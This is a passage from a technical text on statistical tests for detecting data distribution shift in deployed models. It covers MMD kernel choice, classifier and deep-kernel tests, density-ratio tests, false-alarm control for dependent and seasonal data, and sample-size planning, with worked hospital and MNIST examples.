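If the representation is a category, such as the predicted class, a chi-squared test replaces the KS test. It compares each observed count O with the count E expected if both samples had the same proportions, and adds up (O − E)²/E. In the hospital example, the two samples of 200 patients have 18 and 42 alerts, so in each sample E is 30 for patients with an alert and 170 for patients without one. The sum is 11.3, and p is again about 0.001.

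### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It needs a kernel, which is a function that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The squared discrepancy is

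MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ from the deployment distribution. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. With a Gaussian kernel, the converse also holds, so MMD² is 0 only if the distributions are identical. An MMD test can therefore detect any shift in the representation if it has enough data, including the one in Blob.

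The standard unbiased estimate is

[1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over pairs of different points. They leave out the similarity of each point to itself, which is always 1 and would make each sample look too tightly clustered. As a result, the estimate can be negative.

For example, suppose the reference points are 0 and 1, the deployment points are 2 and 3, and σ = 1. Points at distance 1 have similarity e^(−0.5) = 0.6065, points at distance 2 have 0.1353, and points at distance 3 have 0.0111. The two points within each sample are at distance 1, so their similarity is 0.6065. The four cross pairs have similarities 0.1353, 0.0111, 0.6065 and 0.1353, which average 0.2221. The estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.2221 = 0.77.

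To find out whether 0.77 is large, a permutation test computes the same statistic for the other ways of splitting the four points into two pairs:

| Split | Similarity within each pair | Average cross similarity | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.6065 and 0.6065 | 0.2221 | 0.77 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.1353 and 0.1353 | 0.4577 | −0.64 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.0111 and 0.6065 | 0.3709 | −0.12 |

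Before rounding, the three estimates average zero, as they should for an unbiased estimate under the null hypothesis. The real split gives the largest value, but a random shuffle would produce that split one time in three, so p = 1/3. With two points per sample, p cannot be lower however large the shift, so it would still be 1/3 if the deployment points were 1,002 and 1,003. The minimum is 0.1 with three points per sample and about 0.03 with four, so a permutation test at alpha = 0.05 needs at least four.

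The computation MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 points contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain 200 million. The similarities need computing only once, because each shuffle adds them up in a different way. Block tests reduce the computation by dividing the data into blocks, computing the estimate within each block and averaging the results. However, Deka and Sutherland (2023) note in *MMD-B-Fair* that these tests lose power roughly in proportion to the computation they save. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) describes another faster test. In simulations with normal distributions, it had more power than block tests and only slightly less than the full MMD test.

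### Matching the kernel width to the change

The choice of σ can decide whether an MMD test works. If σ is 0.1 in the example with four points, even neighbouring points have a similarity of e^(−50), so all three splits give estimates of practically zero and the test has almost no difference to detect. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) shows that a very wide kernel reduces the test to a comparison of squared distances. This comparison depends only on the means of the two distributions, so the test misses changes in spread or shape.

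A common default, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled data. This works badly when the change occurs at a much smaller scale than the overall spread of the data. In Blob, neighbouring clusters are a distance of 1 apart, and this spacing largely determines the median. The change happens inside clusters with a standard deviation of 0.17, where a kernel of median width gives nearly the same value for any two points.

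English and colleagues measured the effect on Blob and on a shift in MNIST's handwritten digits that removed fours, sixes and eights from the deployment sample. They shrank each digit image to 49 pixels and ran every test 1,000 times at alpha = 0.05. The table gives each test's power.

| Test | Blob, 360 points per sample | MNIST, 200 images per sample |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, median width | 0.055 | 0.084 |
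| MMD, width chosen on half the data | 0.557 | 0.091 |
| MMD, width chosen on additional data | 0.962 | 0.158 |
| MMDAgg, many kernels | 0.935 | 0.585 |
| MMD-FUSE, many kernels | 0.931 | 0.622 |
| Random-forest classifier test | 0.559 | 0.433 |
| English and colleagues' new test | 0.999 | 0.769 |

On Blob, the median width did no better than chance. On MNIST, none of the single Gaussian kernels did well, even with more data. This may be partly because English and colleagues rescaled each pixel by its typical variation for these tests, which gives very large weight to pixels that are almost always blank.

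MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE avoid choosing a single kernel width by computing the statistic for many kernels and combining the results. They calibrate the combined result, so the extra kernels do not cause extra false alarms, as they would if a tester tried several widths and reported the smallest p-value. English and colleagues' new test blends every reference point with every deployment point in unequal proportions, adds noise, and then reverses the proportions. Without a shift, the two sets of blends have the same distribution. The test had the highest power on both datasets, but it takes more computation than a kernel test, and English and colleagues have not yet tried it on data with more than 49 dimensions.

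How narrow should the kernel be? Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, proposes that σ should be about as large as the change itself. The argument begins with tests that compare moments, such as means (order 1) and covariances (order 2). Suppose a change has size ε, on a scale where the data lie between −1 and 1, and involves a fraction f of the points. Kaleche proved that a moment test needs moments of order at least

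N = log(1/f) / (2ε).

If 5% of the points move into a cluster of size 0.1, N is about 15, so means and covariances are far from enough. In numerical calculations, Gaussian functions of the same width as the change came close to this bound. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel compares averages of such functions. The theorem does not cover MMD, so the rule for σ is a prediction, which Kaleche then tested.

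The tests used sentence embeddings in batches of 200. Kaleche replaced a small share of each batch with a compact cluster of known radius and searched for the kernel width that detected it best. Over 26 searches, the best width had a median of 1.12 times the cluster's radius, with half of the values between 1.01 and 1.52 and all of them between 0.65 and 4.07. In the most variable setting, detection peaked at two widths, one near the size of the cluster and the other near the median distance between points. The peaks were nearly equal, and which one was higher varied by chance. In a separate experiment, Kaleche changed the embeddings without altering their mean or covariance. The median heuristic, which sets the width to the median distance between points, had an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Widths of a quarter of that distance or less had an AUROC of 1.00.

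The rule is hard to apply directly, because a tester rarely knows the size of a shift in advance. Kaleche's method of estimating it from the data gave values 1.6 to 3 times too large and needed an ad hoc correction. For general monitoring, combining several widths is safer, and the combination doesn't have to be large. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *DUAL* that five randomly chosen kernels sometimes had more power on Blob than the full set of 20, and they cite earlier results in which going from 10 kernels to 1,000 brought no improvement.

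### Loss of power in high dimension

In Reddi and colleagues' formula, MMD² shrinks as uninformative dimensions are added, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between points. Suppose all coordinates are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the mean of one coordinate shifts by 1. The shift adds 1 to the average squared distance between a reference point and a deployment point. In 10 dimensions, squared distances average about 20, with a standard deviation of 9. In 3,072 dimensions, they average about 6,144, with a standard deviation of 157, so an increase of 1 is much harder to detect. In this example, the sample size the test needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

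Reddi and colleagues give another reason why this problem was easy to overlook, besides the choice of shifts in earlier experiments. The error in estimating MMD² does not grow with dimension, but even a small error can hide a shift if MMD² itself is smaller.

When only one coordinate shifts, extra dimensions weaken KS tests less than MMD. In the same example with 3,072 coordinates and 200 points per sample, an MMD test with the median width detects the shift only about a third of the time. KS tests with a Bonferroni correction detect it almost always, because the gap in the shifted coordinate is about 0.38 and the threshold is 0.24. But if every coordinate shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, MMD combines the small differences and detects the shift almost always, while KS tests detect it only about one time in ten because no single gap is large. This difference may help explain why KS tests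 on single features could match or beat MMD in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments.

### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test uses the accuracy of a domain classifier as its statistic. The procedure is as follows:

1. Label every reference point 0 and every deployment point 1.
2. Train a classifier on half of each sample to predict these labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
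4. Reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly produce.

If the distributions are the same, the labels are unpredictable and the expected accuracy is 50%. With 100 held-out points from each sample, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis approximately follows a binomial distribution, so the test rejects at alpha = 0.05 if the classifier gets at least 113 of 200 right. The held-out samples should be the same size, because with 1,000 reference points and 200 deployment points, a classifier that always answers "reference" would be right 83% of the time.

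The classifier two-sample test can detect any difference that the classifier can learn, including changes in how features relate to each other. Most of the computation is training the classifier. After training, computation time grows only linearly with the number of points, so large samples are less of a problem than for MMD.

A classifier test has low power when the shift affects few inputs. If a tenth of the deployment data have changed, the best possible classifier is only 55% accurate, because the other nine tenths are indistinguishable from reference data. With 200 held-out points, a classifier with 55% true accuracy passes the threshold only about 36% of the time, compared with about 86% for one with 60% true accuracy. In English and colleagues' experiments, the random-forest test, which trained on half of the data, had clearly less power than the tests that combined many kernels on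 the full data.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier is. A classifier that is 99% sure that a point comes from the deployment sample provides more evidence than one that is 51% sure, but accuracy counts each as one correct answer. A variant of the test therefore compares the classifier's average score in the two samples and uses a permutation test to compute the p-value.

### Deep kernels trained for power

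Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, combined MMD with a neural network. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions and all parts of the data in the same way. No single width suits Blob perfectly, because each cluster is stretched by a different amount and in one of two directions. A deep kernel can adapt to each region. It has the form

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

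where φ is a network that computes features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on these features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs and ε is a small number between 0 and 1. The term with ε is a safeguard. Even if the network learns useless features, MMD² with this kernel is still 0 only for identical distributions.

Training needs a target. For large samples of size n each, the power of an MMD test is approximately

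Φ(√n MMD²/s − r/(√n s)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, s/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate under the shift, and r is the threshold that n times the estimate has to exceed. As n grows, the first term increases and the second shrinks, so the best kernel for large samples is the one with the highest ratio J = MMD²/s. Maximising MMD² alone would not work. Doubling the kernel doubles MMD², but it also doubles s and leaves the test unchanged.

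The whole test has four steps:

1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, adjust the network and the kernel widths to increase the estimated ratio J.
3. Fix the kernel and compute the estimate of MMD² on the test part.
4. Obtain the p-value by shuffling the points of the test part.

The kernel is trained on one part of the data and tested on the rest because a flexible kernel can always fit some accidental difference between two finite samples. A p-value computed on the training data would therefore be too small and cause false alarms, unless the tester retrained the kernel for every shuffle of the sample labels.

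Deka and Sutherland point out that J ignores the threshold r, which matters for small samples and weak tests. Suppose J = 0.1 and r/s = 10. The full formula gives 50% power with 100 points per sample and 93% with 400. Without the threshold term, it would give 84% and 98%, and the result could never fall below 50%. The kernel with the highest J is therefore not always the best for a small batch.

A learned kernel whose network has hundreds of thousands of parameters could fit the noise in its training data and fail on the test data. Liu and colleagues proved that this risk disappears as the samples grow. The estimated ratio converges to the true one for all kernels in the family at once, so if there is a single best kernel, training that succeeds in maximising the estimate will approach it. The proof requires bounded parameters and excludes kernels for which s is close to zero. Its error bound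 contains the term √p/n^(1/3) for a network with p parameters. With 100,000 parameters and 1,000 points, this term is above 30, which makes the bound too loose to be useful, so the evidence that deep kernels work on samples of ordinary size is experimental.

A deep kernel test should beat a classifier test, which Liu and colleagues showed is an MMD test with a restricted kernel. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both points to the reference sample and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. Using the product of the two points' scores as the kernel gives the variant that compares average scores. A deep kernel has two advantages over both variants. It is trained for test power rather than prediction. It also fixes only the features before testing, so the test data can be used to find where the distributions differ, whereas a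 classifier test has to apply one fixed function to those data.

The table gives the power that Liu and colleagues measured at alpha = 0.05. The MNIST test compares real digits with digits from a generative network. The Higgs test compares four measurements from simulated particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10.

| Data | Points per sample | Deep kernel | Classifier scores | Classifier accuracy | Gaussian kernel, optimised width |
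|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, real and generated | 200 | 0.555 | 0.234 | 0.193 | 0.188 |
| MNIST, real and generated | 400 | 0.996 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.363 |
| Higgs | 3,000 | 0.403 | 0.399 | 0.257 | 0.376 |
| Higgs | 8,000 | 0.952 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.744 | 0.529 | 0.452 | 0.316 |

The deep kernel was clearly better on images. The CIFAR result is notable because CIFAR-10.1's creators had found no difference between the two sets of images using something close to a classifier accuracy test. On the Higgs data and Blob, which have only a few dimensions and so give a network less to learn, the deep kernel's advantage over classifier scores and the optimised Gaussian kernel was not statistically significant.

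Liu and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and averaged the test power over four datasets. A classifier test based on scores, which uses a linear kernel, averaged 0.658. Training that kernel for power instead raised the average to 0.704, and also using the full deep kernel raised it to 0.761. A deep kernel with features from ordinary classifier training reached only 0.597, so the deep kernel helped only when it was trained for power.

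A deep kernel takes about as much compute to train as a classifier, and the compute for the final MMD test grows quadratically with the sample size. The test has little power if the training split is too small to learn from. The kernel also adapts to the shift in one deployment sample, so a tester would have to retrain it to look for a different shift.

Later studies have mostly built on the deep kernel. Zhou and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the deep kernel, found that several kernels trained together tend to become near copies of one another. Their test, DUAL, collects the MMD² estimates of all kernels in a vector U and combines them as n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U, where Σ contains the covariances of the n-scaled estimates under the null hypothesis. This gives little extra weight to a kernel that repeats what another measures. Diversity alone is not enough, since in one example on Blob, adding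 a very different but weak kernel to a strong one helped less than adding a near copy. DUAL therefore also drops components that point in different directions in the training and test data. It had more power than a single deep kernel, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE on Blob, MNIST and ImageNet photographs.

Two simpler changes may also increase the power of MMD tests. Hospitals often have far more reference data than recent data, but the deep-kernel test uses samples of equal size. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) adapts the training and the test to unequal samples and reports more power from using all the available data. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), which mainly develops closeness tests, rescales MMD by how concentrated the two distributions are. It reports more power than plain MMD with the same kernel,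 including deep kernels.

The training can also be skipped. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) computes features with a network trained on other data. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two samples' average features, multiplied by mn/(m + n). The network processes each image only once, and the permutation test then shuffles the labels. All the data can go into the test, which helps when samples are small. But the test detects only changes in the average features, and it works only if the network, which was trained for another purpose, has learned something relevant to the shift.

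### Tests based on the density ratio

MMD averages smooth functions over the data, so a narrow spike of new points can be almost invisible to it. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, start from the density ratio r(z) = p(z)/q(z), which says how much more common inputs like z are in one distribution than in the other. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over the second distribution:

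D_f = E f(r(y)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

If the distributions are the same, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The choice of f determines how much weight small and large ratios get. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which weights large ratios heavily.

The test first estimates the ratio on one part of the data with a kernel method. A regularisation term pulls the estimate towards 1, so that a few stray points do not produce extreme values. It then computes the divergence on the rest of the data. For the chi-squared divergence, the formula is

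2 × (average of r over the x points) − (average of r² over the y points) − 1.

A permutation test provides the p-value, so the false alarm rate stays at or below alpha even if the estimate of the ratio is poor. Ribero and colleagues also proved that the power approaches 1 as the samples grow, if the ratio is smooth and stays between fixed positive limits. A new disease with X-rays unlike any in the reference data would violate this assumption, so the proof would not apply, though the test might still detect the disease. Estimating the ratio also requires inverting a matrix with one row per point. With standard methods, the computing time for this grows faster with sample size than it does for MMD.

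Ribero and colleagues compared several such tests with MMD on two kinds of shift. MMD had the most power when they added smooth waves to a uniform distribution. The other shift comes from particle physics, where a new particle would appear as a narrow peak in an energy spectrum. The reference spectrum falls exponentially and contains 2,000 expected events, and the shift adds up to 100 events in a peak of width 0.01. Twenty added events make up only 1% of the data but raise the density at the centre of the peak to about 23 times its previous value. MMD had low power for small peaks. DrMMD, a test based on a regularised chi-squared divergence, did best among the individual tests at every peak size.

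DrMMD is an MMD test with a modified kernel, so its success shows only that an ordinary kernel is unsuited to narrow peaks, not that MMD is. A test based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence also detected small peaks well, but its power stopped rising beyond 40 added events, and it did badly on another problem with ten dimensions. Ribero and colleagues concluded that no single test is best for all shifts. Their combined test, f-Agg, runs all of the tests and corrects for the number of them. On the smooth waves, where MMD was strongest, f-Agg came second with only slightly less power.

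## Controlling false alarms and planning the sample size

A test at alpha = 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 5% only if its assumptions hold. Testers often break them by fitting the representation on the samples under test, treating related observations as independent, or choosing a reference sample that lacks some of the normal variation in the data. Any of these can raise the false alarm rate to several times 5%, and in some experiments the rate came close to 100%.

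### Fitting and testing on separate data

Suppose a tester computes 32 features, picks the one with the largest gap between the two samples and tests it at the 5% level as if it were the only candidate. If the features are independent, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. The same problem is larger for a trained kernel or domain classifier if the tester reuses the training data for the test.

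For deep kernels, the remedy was to train on separate data or to retrain for every shuffle. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026), a review of tests for finding when a change occurred, gives the same two options for any representation fitted with the sample labels. Retraining uses all the data, but 1,000 shuffles require 1,000 rounds of training. That is feasible for choosing among a few kernel widths, but rarely for a neural network.

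Splitting the data between training and testing reduces power. With 1,000 observations per sample, a comparison of means has 80% power to detect a shift of 0.125 standard deviations. If half the data go into training, the shift has to be 0.177 standard deviations for the same power. Liu and colleagues derived how the best split changes with the amount of data. When the total grows sixteenfold, from 1,000 to 16,000 points, the training part should grow only about ninefold, which leaves a larger share for testing. The result does not determine the best split for a given sample, because it leaves out constants that depend on the problem.

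Fitting that ignores the sample labels needs neither remedy. For example, shuffling the labels does not change the median distance between points in the pooled data or the principal components of the pooled data, so the permutation test stays valid. Principal components fitted on the reference sample alone do need a remedy, because they adapt to chance patterns in that sample that the deployment sample does not share.

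A model's training data makes a poor reference sample for tests on its features because the model has adapted to that data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how widely the last-layer features of each class spread around their average, relative to the distance between classes. With long training, the features of all training images in a class moved towards a single point, while the features of new images from the same distribution stayed spread out. The larger the samples, the more likely a test is to mistake this difference for a shift.

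The effect was weaker in some networks. It does not occur in models trained for less than one pass through their data, including many large models trained on internet text, because they never see an example twice. For other models, held-out data is the safe choice, and Seldon's *Model Uncertainty*, a documentation page for drift-detection software, also recommends it.

### Several observations from one patient

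X-rays of the same patient resemble each other more than X-rays of different patients. Suppose a hospital has four images per patient, and the correlation between images of the same patient is 0.5. The variance of the sample average is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent images, so 400 images carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. Comparing means as if the images were independent gives a false alarm rate of about 22% instead of 5%.

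A yeast experiment shows the same problem in real data. *Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports data on one strain grown at 146 positions on laboratory plates, with four populations per position, and compares the four populations at each position with all the others. Although every population was the same strain, t-tests gave p-values below 0.05 in 25.3% of comparisons and rank tests in 13.7%, because populations at the same position resembled one another. The study replaced these tests with a permutation test that resampled at two levels.

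For shift detection, the remedy is to shuffle whole patients, so that all images of a patient move together. Roschewitz and colleagues did this with their mammograms, which come in sets of four per exam. They kept one exam per patient, sampled whole exams, and shuffled whole exams in the MMD test. The standard formula for KS p-values treats every image as independent. This may be one reason their output test had too many false alarms on the mammograms, although they attribute the excess to class imbalance. Keeping one image per patient, or averaging each patient's images, makes any test usable but discards some information.

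### Data in time order

Sensor readings, video frames and hourly admissions resemble the ones just before them. A permutation test spreads these similar observations across both samples, which makes the shuffled samples more alike than two real stretches of time would be, even without a shift. The threshold is therefore too low, and the test raises too many false alarms.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured how dependence between successive points affects the false alarm rate of an MMD test at alpha = 0.05. They compared samples with identical distributions, and generated some of them with an algorithm that draws each point from the previous one. The false alarm rate was 4% when the points in both samples were independent, 53% when one sample had this dependence and 68% when both did. On synthetic sounds it was at least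 96%. *Distributional change point analysis* (2026) reports the same failure in existing methods for finding a change in a sequence. Those methods kept to a 5% false alarm rate on independent data, but raised an alarm on every unchanged sequence with dependence.

The autocorrelation time gives a rough idea of how much information a dependent sequence contains. It is 1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …), where rₖ is the correlation between observations k steps apart. If r₁ = 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the sum is 1 and the autocorrelation time is 3. The average of 500 such observations is then about as precise as the average of 167 independent ones.

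Block permutation cuts the sequence into runs of consecutive observations and shuffles the runs, which preserves the dependence inside each one. In a simulation by Song, shuffling single observations gave false alarms in 48.8% of 1,000 unchanged sequences. Longer blocks reduced the rate:

| Block length | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 15 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.5% |

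Power fell as the blocks grew. Long blocks also leave few units to shuffle. For example, cutting 400 observations into blocks of 100 leaves four blocks, too few for the p-value to fall to 0.05.

*DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in how variables depend on each other, sets the block length from the autocorrelation time. On one type of autocorrelated series without a change, shuffling in blocks lowered the false alarm rate from 24.5% to between 3.5% and 5%. But for the weaker of two simulated changes, the block test raised an alarm only 7% of the time, no more often than without a change. The ordinary shuffle raised an alarm for that change 25% of the time, but its false alarm rate in the same setting was 19%.

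Chwialkowski and colleagues instead use the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each observation's contribution to the test statistic by a random weight. The weights change slowly, so neighbouring observations get similar ones. Repeating this with many sets of weights gives the spread of the statistic under the null hypothesis. The method lowered the false alarm rate to 5–11% on the generated points and 11–15% on the sounds, but it is guaranteed to reach 5% only as the samples grow. In *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026), the weights had to change more slowly when dependence was strong, but weights that changed too slowly made the test overly cautious. With 250 observations or fewer, calibration became very imprecise as dependence increased.

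### Normal variation between days

Block methods allow neighbouring observations to be related, but they assume that the distribution stays the same over time. Incoming data often violate this assumption. A hospital sees more flu in winter and more injuries at weekends, so a Sunday batch is not a random draw from a week of admissions.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, and its daily average varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. A tester compares 500 observations from one day with a large reference sample from many days. The sampling error of the daily average is only 0.045, so normal day-to-day variation triggers an alarm on about 42% of ordinary days. With 5,000 observations per day, the rate rises to about 78%, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to differences that are real but unimportant.

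Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, simulated attacks on real time series of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths. Half of the test cases contained an attack, but with a threshold set by ordinary resampling, the test raised an alarm in every case. When they instead set the threshold by resampling continuous stretches of clean data, which contain the normal changes over time, the test detected only 9% of attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. With a more flexible density model, it detected 63% of attacks on the energy data, but only 55% of its alarms were correct, barely more than the 50% it would get by always raising one.

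*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports the same trade-off for detectors that use labels. Thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real streams in their original order. Thresholds set on the ordered streams removed the false alarms but also nearly all the power. Dependence between neighbouring observations explained part of the excess false alarms, and real drift in the streams caused the rest.

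A threshold that allows for all normal variation can therefore hide the shifts that matter. It is often better to remove predictable variation before testing. A hospital can compare Sundays with Sundays and January with earlier Januaries, or use batches that cover a whole week. The reference sample should also resemble the data on which the developers validated the model, as Roschewitz and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a recent reference sample may already contain the shift.

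### How many observations a test needs

With K features, a Bonferroni correction and samples of size m and n, the smallest gap that a KS test reports as significant is about

D = √( ln(2K/α) (m + n) / (2mn) ).

With 500 observations per sample and alpha = 0.05, the threshold is 0.086 for one feature and 0.120 for 32. It depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, so it rises slowly as the correction covers more tests.

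Planning a sample size also requires a guess at the shift. For a comparison of means, each sample needs about

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

observations, where δ is the shift in standard deviations. The number z₁ is how many standard errors the observed difference has to exceed, which is 1.96 for one test at 5% and 3.16 after correcting for 32. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If δ = 0.2, one feature requires 2 × 2.80² / 0.04, or about 390 observations per sample.

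| Tests corrected for | Smallest significant KS gap, 500 per sample | Sample size for a mean shift of 0.2 | Sample size if only a tenth of inputs shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.086 | 390 | 39,000 |
| 32 features | 0.120 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 32 features on 30 days | 0.145 | 1,200 | 119,000 |

The last column is a hundred times larger because a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a tenth of the inputs moves the overall average by only 0.02, and the required sample size grows with the square of 1/δ. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit shifts that affect few inputs. It would help if each affected input looked unusual on its own, but an input that has moved by 0.2 standard deviations does not.

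These sample sizes are for comparing means of roughly normal features. A KS test needs about one and a half times as many observations to detect the same shift, because it is also sensitive to changes in spread and shape. Dependence between observations increases the required size too. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, it takes about 980 images to match 390 independent observations. If the reference sample is much larger than the deployment sample, the deployment sample can be about half the size in the table, or roughly 200 observations for one feature and 400 for 32.

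### Testing every day

If a hospital runs a valid 5% test on 30 independent days without a shift, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. On average there will be 1.5 false alarms.

Daily tests are not quite independent if they all use the same reference sample. When that sample is unusual, many days will look different from it. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) shows that sharing a comparison group leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but makes the number more variable. For comparisons of means with a reference sample as large as each daily batch, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days falls to about 50%. The average is still 1.5, so months with false alarms tend to have several. With a much larger reference sample, the probability is close to 79% again.

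Searching past data for the date of a change is also repeated testing. In Song's simulations, a threshold meant for testing one date chosen in advance gave false alarm rates of 30% to 51% when the search covered all possible dates.

A Bonferroni correction can cover a fixed number of days. Testing at 0.05/30 each day keeps the probability of any false alarm in the month at or below 5%, but requires the larger samples shown in the table's last row. The correction does not work for monitoring with no planned end, because the permitted level per test would shrink towards zero. Sequential methods address this by controlling false alarms over the whole stream.

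### Measuring false alarms and power before deployment

A developer can check most of these problems by simulation, using data from normal operation that played no part in training the model or fitting the representation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a reference sample and a deployment sample that do not overlap, in the way the monitor will later collect them. If it will compare consecutive weeks, draw whole weeks in their original order, and keep each patient's data together.
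2. Run the complete test, including any fitting, correction and resampling, and record whether it raises an alarm.
3. Repeat many times. The share of runs with an alarm is the false alarm rate.
4. If the rate is too high, fix the cause or raise the threshold, then check the result on data not used for this adjustment.
5. Add a shift to the deployment samples, such as a different mix of scanners, a missing class or blurred images, and repeat. The share of runs with an alarm is now the power.
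6. Vary the size of the shift, the share of inputs affected and the number of observations, and choose the smallest batch that gives enough power for the shifts that matter.

The developer can simulate 30 days of monitoring by repeatedly running the test on sequences of 30 batches and counting how many sequences contain at least one alarm.

More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will typically fall between 2% and 8% with 200 repetitions, the number Roschewitz and colleagues used, and between about 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000. These ranges assume independent repetitions. If all the samples come from the same few weeks, more repetitions cannot show how the test behaves in other weeks.

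Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran this kind of check on five detectors, using 30 simulated days of census data with no shift. One was the Population Stability Index (PSI), common in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into bins and adds up (a − e) ln(a/e), where e is a bin's share of the reference sample and a is its share of the new one. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as a shift, whatever the sample size. But with ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for n new observations, or 0.18 when n = 50. The dataset has 14 features, and PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than one with batches of 250.

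The results for the KS and MMD tests are harder to interpret. A 5% test run daily should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but these tests averaged at most 0.4. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, yet the published counts are identical with and without it, so the software may have applied the same threshold in both cases. The daily batches were also drawn at random from the reference data, so the simulation did not include ordinary day-to-day variation.

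Past batches can also be used to set the threshold directly. A hospital could compare each of 19 normal weeks with a separate reference sample, record the test statistic, and raise an alarm if a new week's statistic exceeded all 19. If the 20 weeks are exchangeable, the new one has the largest value with probability 1/20, so the false alarm rate is 5%, even if patients within a week are related or weeks vary at random. The rule fails if the weeks follow a trend or season. For example, a threshold based on 19 weeks from one summer would not suit the first week of flu.

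## Finding which features or relations have changed

A well-calibrated test can show that the deployment data differ from the reference data, but not what changed. If an MMD test on 25 measurements per patient rejects the null hypothesis, the cause could be a faulty blood-pressure cuff, an older group of patients or a database error, and each needs a different response.

Testing each feature separately misses changes in the relations between features, as in the Blob example. Suppose a database error attaches each patient's kidney result to a different patient. The column still contains the same numbers, so a KS test on it detects no change, even though the column is now useless. Separate tests can also flag too many features. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, blood pressure and kidney function shift along with age, even if both depend on age as before.

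### Testing each feature given all the others

Kulinski and colleagues wanted to identify which sensors in a network an attacker had taken over. An attacker who controls one sensor can replay its readings from the previous day, which keeps that sensor's distribution intact. But if the attacker cannot observe the other sensors, the replayed readings will not fit what those sensors currently record.

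Their test therefore compares the distribution of each feature given all the others. If xⱼ is feature j, x₋ⱼ is the list of all other features, p is the reference distribution and q is the deployment distribution, the null hypothesis for feature j is

q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for all values of x₋ⱼ.

In the example of the older patients, this hypothesis is false only for age. The distribution of blood pressure given age and the other features has not changed, but a patient with a given blood pressure and kidney function is now likely to be older.

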